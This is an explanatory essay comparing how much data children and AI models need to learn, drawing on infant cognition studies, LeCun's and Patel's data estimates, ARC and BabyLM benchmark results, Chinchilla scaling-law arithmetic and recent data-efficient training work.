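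V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on one set of tests and 66% and 62% on two others, where chance is 50%. Untrained networks were close to chance. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still beat chance, and 1,289 hours, about as long as a four-month-old has been awake, were enough for high scores. So a machine can learn that objects persist without core knowledge built in. But in a breakdown by type of event, V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions, and solidity is among the first things infants seem to grasp. Its success also doesn't show how babies come to know these things. Wood and colleagues' chicks had never seen one object pass behind another, so they could not have learned from examples as V-JEPA did.

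### Counting what a child sees

LeCun also disputes the claim that children learn from very little data. He argues that they hear few words but see an enormous amount. He first estimated how much visual data they take in in early 2024, and later revised his figures. Both versions assume that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and that each optic nerve has a million fibres.

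| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| Child's visual input by age four | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Model's training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Size of the text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 9 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's input divided by the model's | about 58 | about 1.3 |

The rate per fibre matters most. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or slightly more than one byte per fibre. This estimate supports the later version. Some frontier models now train on 100 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, and the child would have taken in about a third as much.

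These totals measure how much data the nerve can carry, and most of that data repeats from one moment to the next. High-definition video streams at about 5 megabits a second. At that rate, video of four years of waking life would take up 3.6 × 10¹³ bytes, less than a third of LeCun's lower figure. LeCun answers that repetition is useful because a system that learns by prediction needs patterns to predict. That is a fair point about learning how objects move, but it doesn't explain how a child learns grammar or the meaning of "yesterday" from so few words.

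Patel estimates sensory input to be much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A hundred billion would be about 260 tokens for every waking second. Adding these sensory tokens to the 200 million tokens of language reduces the gap with a frontier model from a factor of up to a million to between a hundred and a few thousand. But Patel doubts that the extra data matters much, because people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as everyone else.

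Blindness is the better test of whether the volume of visual data makes human learning efficient. Each auditory nerve has only about 30,000 fibres, so by LeCun's method a blind child loses nearly all the data that comes in through the eyes and ears. Blind children still learn to talk and reason, and they go on to study anything that others do, which makes the explanation hard to believe. But they could still learn a great deal about objects and space through touch and movement, so they don't show that a mind could develop from words alone.

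Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than 200 million tokens, and that this is still enough. That may be true of some, but a deaf child whose parents sign fluently probably gets about as much language as a hearing child. Individual signs take longer to produce than spoken words, but signers convey ideas at about the same rate as speakers.

More than 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, and many of these parents don't sign. Some deaf children reach school age with very little language of any kind. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues reported in 2002 that deaf adults who had grown up this way and first learned American Sign Language at school still had trouble with its grammar. Adults who had learned to speak before they became deaf and started signing at similar ages did far better.

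In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues, including Spelke, studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language. The four held jobs, used money and communicated with gestures of their own, but they could not reliably match the number of items in a set when it had more than three. Although their approximate sense of number was intact and they had taken in decades of visual data, they lacked a language with a counting system.

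People deprived of language also miss schooling and ordinary conversation, so the lack of language may not be the only cause. But these cases still limit how far Patel's reply applies. Children can do without most of their sensory data, but they seem to need language, and early. A few million words spoken to or near a child may therefore matter far more than their size in bytes suggests.

### Infancy as pretraining, and children as explorers

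If children do have a pretraining stage, it may come after birth. Rhodri Cusack, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Christine Charvet proposed this in a 2024 paper, *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*. They compared the order of events in brain development across species and found that the human brain at birth is not especially immature next to those of animals that become independent much sooner. This conflicts with the usual explanation for human helplessness, that babies must be born early, with immature brains, to fit through the birth canal. They suggest that infants spend the helpless period learning general representations, as a model does in pretraining, and that these make later learning fast.

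Some evidence suggests that the first months matter in this way. In 2001, Richard Le Grand and colleagues tested 14 people who had been born with cataracts in both eyes and had surgery when they were two to six months old. At least nine years later, they were still worse than others at telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of the features. Later experience had not made up for what they missed, although a critical period would explain this as well as pretraining would.

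The proposal explains why a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours, but not how an infant could build a foundation model from so little data. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a baby hears about 7 million words in the first year, far fewer than a language model trains on. Counting vision raises the total to about 26 trillion bytes by LeCun's later method, which is closer to a model's pretraining data, but then it is hard to explain how blind children learn without visual input.

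Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks children and language models do different things. In a 2025 article in Science, Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans called large models "cultural and social technologies", comparable to writing, print and markets, which let people use what others have found out. On this view, the closest human counterpart of pretraining is culture. The trillions of tokens used in pretraining are a record of what people have written over centuries, and neither a genome nor a baby contains a comparable record.

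Children also have to find things out for themselves, and Gopnik sees childhood as a protected time for exploration. Emily Liquin and Gopnik tested this in 2022 with a game in which a rule determined whether each block earned a reward or a penalty. Adults tended to avoid blocks that looked risky, so they often didn't discover that their first guess about the rule was wrong. Children tried more blocks and incurred more penalties, but they learned the true rule more often.

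Learners who choose what to try can need far less data. For example, if a thousand closed boxes in a row hold red balls up to some point and blue balls after it, a child who chooses which box to open can find that point in ten tries by halving the possibilities each time. Someone who opens boxes at random will need about 670 tries on average. Few real problems are this tidy, but a model in pretraining is always like the person opening boxes at random, because it can't choose which sentence comes next.

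Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik compared children with language models in 2023. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. A ruler belongs with a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object in such problems about 85% of the time, and adults about 95%. The models tested, including GPT-4, chose it less often than the children did. Those models are now several generations old, and the test involved choosing from a list, so it measured inventiveness more than exploration. Gopnik's description also fits pretraining better than the reinforcement learning that now follows it. But engineers still pick most of the tasks in reinforcement learning, whereas toddlers pick most of their own.

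## Tests on machines: puzzles, child-sized training sets and scaling laws

To compare a child and a machine as learners, we have to allow for what each already knows. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet did this by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Skill alone is a poor guide because developers can raise it by adding training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet's formula divides what a learner achieves on unfamiliar tasks by the sum of its priors and its experience, so innate knowledge lowers the score just as practice does.

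Chollet's definition suggests that our ancestors' experience counts only as the information a person inherits, however many lives it took to find. He called evolution an "extremely low-bandwidth" channel and, like Spelke, expected people to share most of their innate knowledge with other animals. People also inherit ways of learning, such as a tendency to look for causes. Chollet thought a test shouldn't correct for these, because they are the intelligence it is meant to measure.

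### Chollet's puzzles

His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses puzzles meant to require only core knowledge. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid contains several kinds of small shape, and the answer is the shape that appears most often. The solver must see groups of squares as objects, count them and compare the totals, but needs no language or schooling. Chollet admitted that the puzzles might not match what people are born with, and that someone might find a shortcut.

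In June 2024 he told Patel that ordinary people recruited online had scored about 85%. Jack Cole's 240-million-parameter language model, one of the best AI systems, had reached 35%. It had trained on millions of computer-generated ARC puzzles, and it kept adjusting its weights for each puzzle during the test. Without that adjustment, such models scored 1 or 2%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. Reasoning models have since come close to the maximum, although *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that solves a puzzle has really learned a rule it can use elsewhere.

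ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet set up with Mike Knoop to run the contests, has released two harder versions.

| Test | Human result | Early AI result | Recent AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 85% on average | 35% in June 2024 | Close to the maximum |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | People solved every puzzle | 24% in the 2025 contest | 91.25% in the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | People solved every game | 0.51% in March 2026 | 81.2% in the standard setup, 100% with the developer's own memory features |

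The latest scores are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the March figure is from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and they score higher for using fewer actions. About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The organisers had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. They had also made the baseline easier for the model to beat by using the median instead of the second-best player, the earlier baseline described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

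GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% only when the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves. In the standard setup, which kept only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. In March 2026, as The Decoder reported, Chollet argued that a true AGI would need no special help, because ordinary people don't. ARC Prize, in an announcement that Chollet reviewed, calls the model's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. A fourth version of the benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

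These scores weaken Patel's claim that pretrained models learn new skills inefficiently. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it learned each game in context, with less trial and error than most people. But pretraining alone did not produce this ability. In March 2026, language models without a reasoning stage still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1.

### Solvers that never read the internet

If a model is trained on trillions of tokens, its training data includes many descriptions of games and puzzles, so its success can't show how much knowledge a learner needs to begin with. Chollet therefore wanted to see a solver trained only on core knowledge.

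Some very small networks come closer to this. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million weights and was trained on no text. It drafts an answer, then repeatedly runs the same two-layer network to correct it. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, above many language models of the time, and its paper won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper competition. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that did about as well on ARC-AGI-1 after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. By December 2026, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

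So a solver can do fairly well without training on internet data. But these networks still practise much more than a person does. The Tiny Recursive Model trains on up to a thousand altered copies of each puzzle, and both it and Vakde's network learn from the worked examples in the test puzzles, without seeing the test answers. Vakde also says that every concept in the test puzzles appears in the training puzzles. CompressARC, another network, has no earlier training and learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1, depending on the set of puzzles, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

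Case and Danger took the opposite approach in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* and built the knowledge in by hand. Their program searches for short rules that explain the examples, guided by detectors for core-knowledge features, and has no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. A compact prior can replace a lot of training when the tasks are designed around it. Language is a harder test because nobody designed it around a known list of priors.

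### Learning language from a child's share of words

In the BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, researchers train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. One track allows 100 million words, roughly half of Patel's figure for a whole childhood, and another allows 10 million. Much of the text is speech to children, conversation, subtitles and simple books.

The winner in 2024 was GPT-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel. It learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words using the text on either side. After training on 100 million words, it chose the grammatical sentence in about 86% of pairs in a standard test, close to the 89% that individual people score. With 10 million words it scored about 81%. But on a test of basic knowledge about the world, such as how objects and people behave, the 100-million-word version scored about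 58%, where guessing would give 50%. A network can therefore learn most of the grammar in the test from about as many words as a child hears, but this one learned very little common sense from them.

Several ideas borrowed from childhood did not help much. In 2023 many teams arranged the text from easy to hard, usually with little or no benefit. In 2024 no entry that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' own baseline models. The amount of computation mattered more, and some winning models had trained on the same text hundreds of times. In 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes through the text and added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a teacher model. These results don't rule out an innate prior for language, since most entrants changed the training method or the architecture and had no outer loop to search for such a prior.

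Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did use an outer loop, in a 2025 paper in Nature Communications. Their network trained on a few examples from an artificial language, and the outer loop then changed the network's starting weights so that it would have learned more from those same examples. After about 25,000 such languages, and before any training on English, the starting weights contained a prior, meaning a preference for the kinds of structure those languages shared, such as repetition and nesting.

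The prior made a large difference on new artificial languages. From a handful of examples, the network with the prior learned about as well as a much slower program in which researchers had written the same assumptions explicitly. An ordinary network of the same design needed far more examples. Researchers then trained both networks on roughly 8.5 million words of speech to children, and the prior only slightly improved word prediction and results on grammar tests.

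This experiment is one of the closest to what evolution may have done, and it supports the idea that an outer loop can produce a fast learner without storing the skill itself. But an assumption about the form of sentences did little to reduce the amount of English the network had to learn. The outer loop could also set every starting weight separately, which a genome can't do for a human brain.

### Would a larger model need less data?

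A brain may learn from less data than a language model simply because it is bigger. Larger language models learn more from each token, and Patel estimates that the brain has about twenty times as many synapses as a frontier model has weights. He answers this objection with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the formula in 2022, in the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

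L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average loss, N its number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are penalties, the first for having too few weights and the second for having too little data. Because the formula adds them separately, more weights can remove the first penalty but can't reduce the second.

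If engineers divide a fixed amount of computation, proportional to N times D, between weights and data so that the loss is as low as possible, then α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. The size penalty, A/N^α, is therefore β/α times the data penalty, B/D^β, and the two add up to 1 + β/α times the data penalty. With unlimited weights, the size penalty would disappear, and the data penalty could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returned to its old value. Because the data penalty is inversely proportional to D^β, the model could reach that loss with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data.

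The published values are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and found that the published values fitted it badly. Their corrected values, about 0.348 and 0.366, reduce the saving to a factor of about 7.1. A model with as many weights as the brain has synapses would save even less. Compared with a model of 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens, it would need about 2.2 times less data by the original fit and 4.7 times less by the corrected one.

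The limit of seven or eight applies only to models that balance size and data. Companies often train small models on far more text than that balance calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The two fits imply that a model of unlimited size could match it with 55 to 170 times less data. Even the larger reduction would leave about 90 billion tokens, around 450 times what Patel thinks a child gets.

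Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". The formula supports this only in part. It describes one kind of network, trained in one way on web text, and the largest model in the study had about 16 billion weights, so applying it to a model of unlimited size is a very long extrapolation. It also measures how well a model predicts the next token, and people did worse at this than even small language models when Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested them in 2022. A person who can drive, cook and hold a job may have a very high loss on web text, so we can't place people on the curve. The calculation does show that making today's models bigger, without changing anything else, would not let them learn from much less text.

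### Many connections, little data

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, has long thought the brain faces a different problem from a language model. In 2014 he pointed out that we have about 10¹⁴ synapses but live for about 10⁹ seconds, so we have far more parameters than data. By Patel's figures, a frontier model has about 20 training tokens for every weight, whereas a person has about 500,000 synapses for every word they have heard or read by adulthood. In 2023 Hinton told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections. He suggested that its learning algorithm might therefore be better than ours.

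On this view, evolution produced a learning method that gets as much as possible from limited experience, while engineers developed one that stores as much as possible in a limited number of weights. Each would look inefficient by the other's standard. This explains much of the gap without supposing that the genome stores skills. But if the Chinchilla formula is even roughly right, a difference in size would not be enough, and the learning method would have to differ too.

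Engineers had little reason to look for such a method while new text was plentiful, but that has started to change. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens, also Patel's estimate for a childhood, with unlimited computation. When they only used bigger models and more passes through the text, the models memorised it. The researchers prevented this by penalising large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual, then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the best version of this method would need about a fifth of the data their baseline needs. In early 2026, Q Labs reported a tenfold reduction in the data needed in NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest where entrants train on 100 million tokens and can use as much computation as they like.

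These gains came quickly and from fairly simple changes, so current training methods clearly use more data than they need. The gains also fit Hinton's description, since the researchers used many more weights than usual for the amount of text. But a tenfold improvement is still small compared with a gap of a thousandfold or more, and nobody knows whether similar improvements will continue.

### Does the gap matter?

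One objection to Patel's comparison is that human learning is better matched with what a finished model learns in context than with its pretraining. Patel made this argument himself in 2024, when he told Chollet about Google's Gemini 1.5. The model received a grammar book and a dictionary for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and could then translate into it. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit in such tests came from the book's example translations and little from its grammar explanations. That makes the model less like a student reading a textbook, but it was still learning from a small amount of material.

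GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence, because nobody gave the model rules to read. They also show a weakness of learning in context. The model's score fell by more than a third when the surrounding software discarded its reasoning between moves. Unlike people, who usually keep what they learn from one day to the next, a model with fixed weights keeps only what someone saves for it. To make a new skill permanent, developers have to train the weights again, which is much less efficient than human learning. Patel writes that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, whereas reinforcement learning has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

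Patel nevertheless thinks developers can afford this. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. A model can do it once, and the company can spread the cost over billions of sessions. This approach suits common office tasks, since the same practice serves a huge number of users. It works less well for jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems, including, in his view, software engineering. In June he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

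Patel also thinks data explains most of the recent progress, and better model design less. His evidence is that openly available models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, but they can't see its architecture or training methods, so they should have fallen further behind if those mattered most. This is suggestive at most, because competitors can also learn methods from publications or from engineers they hire, or discover them independently.

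AI companies hope to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. Patel's June essay left open whether models that learn so inefficiently could do that, but by November he was much more confident. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it has advanced so fast in mathematics. Mathematics is unusually favourable because a computer can check proofs, so a model can practise with little human help. Some AI research can be checked in a similar way, by measuring whether a new training method lowers the loss on a fixed amount of text. But each test can take weeks and a lot of hardware, so an automated researcher may itself need to learn from few examples.
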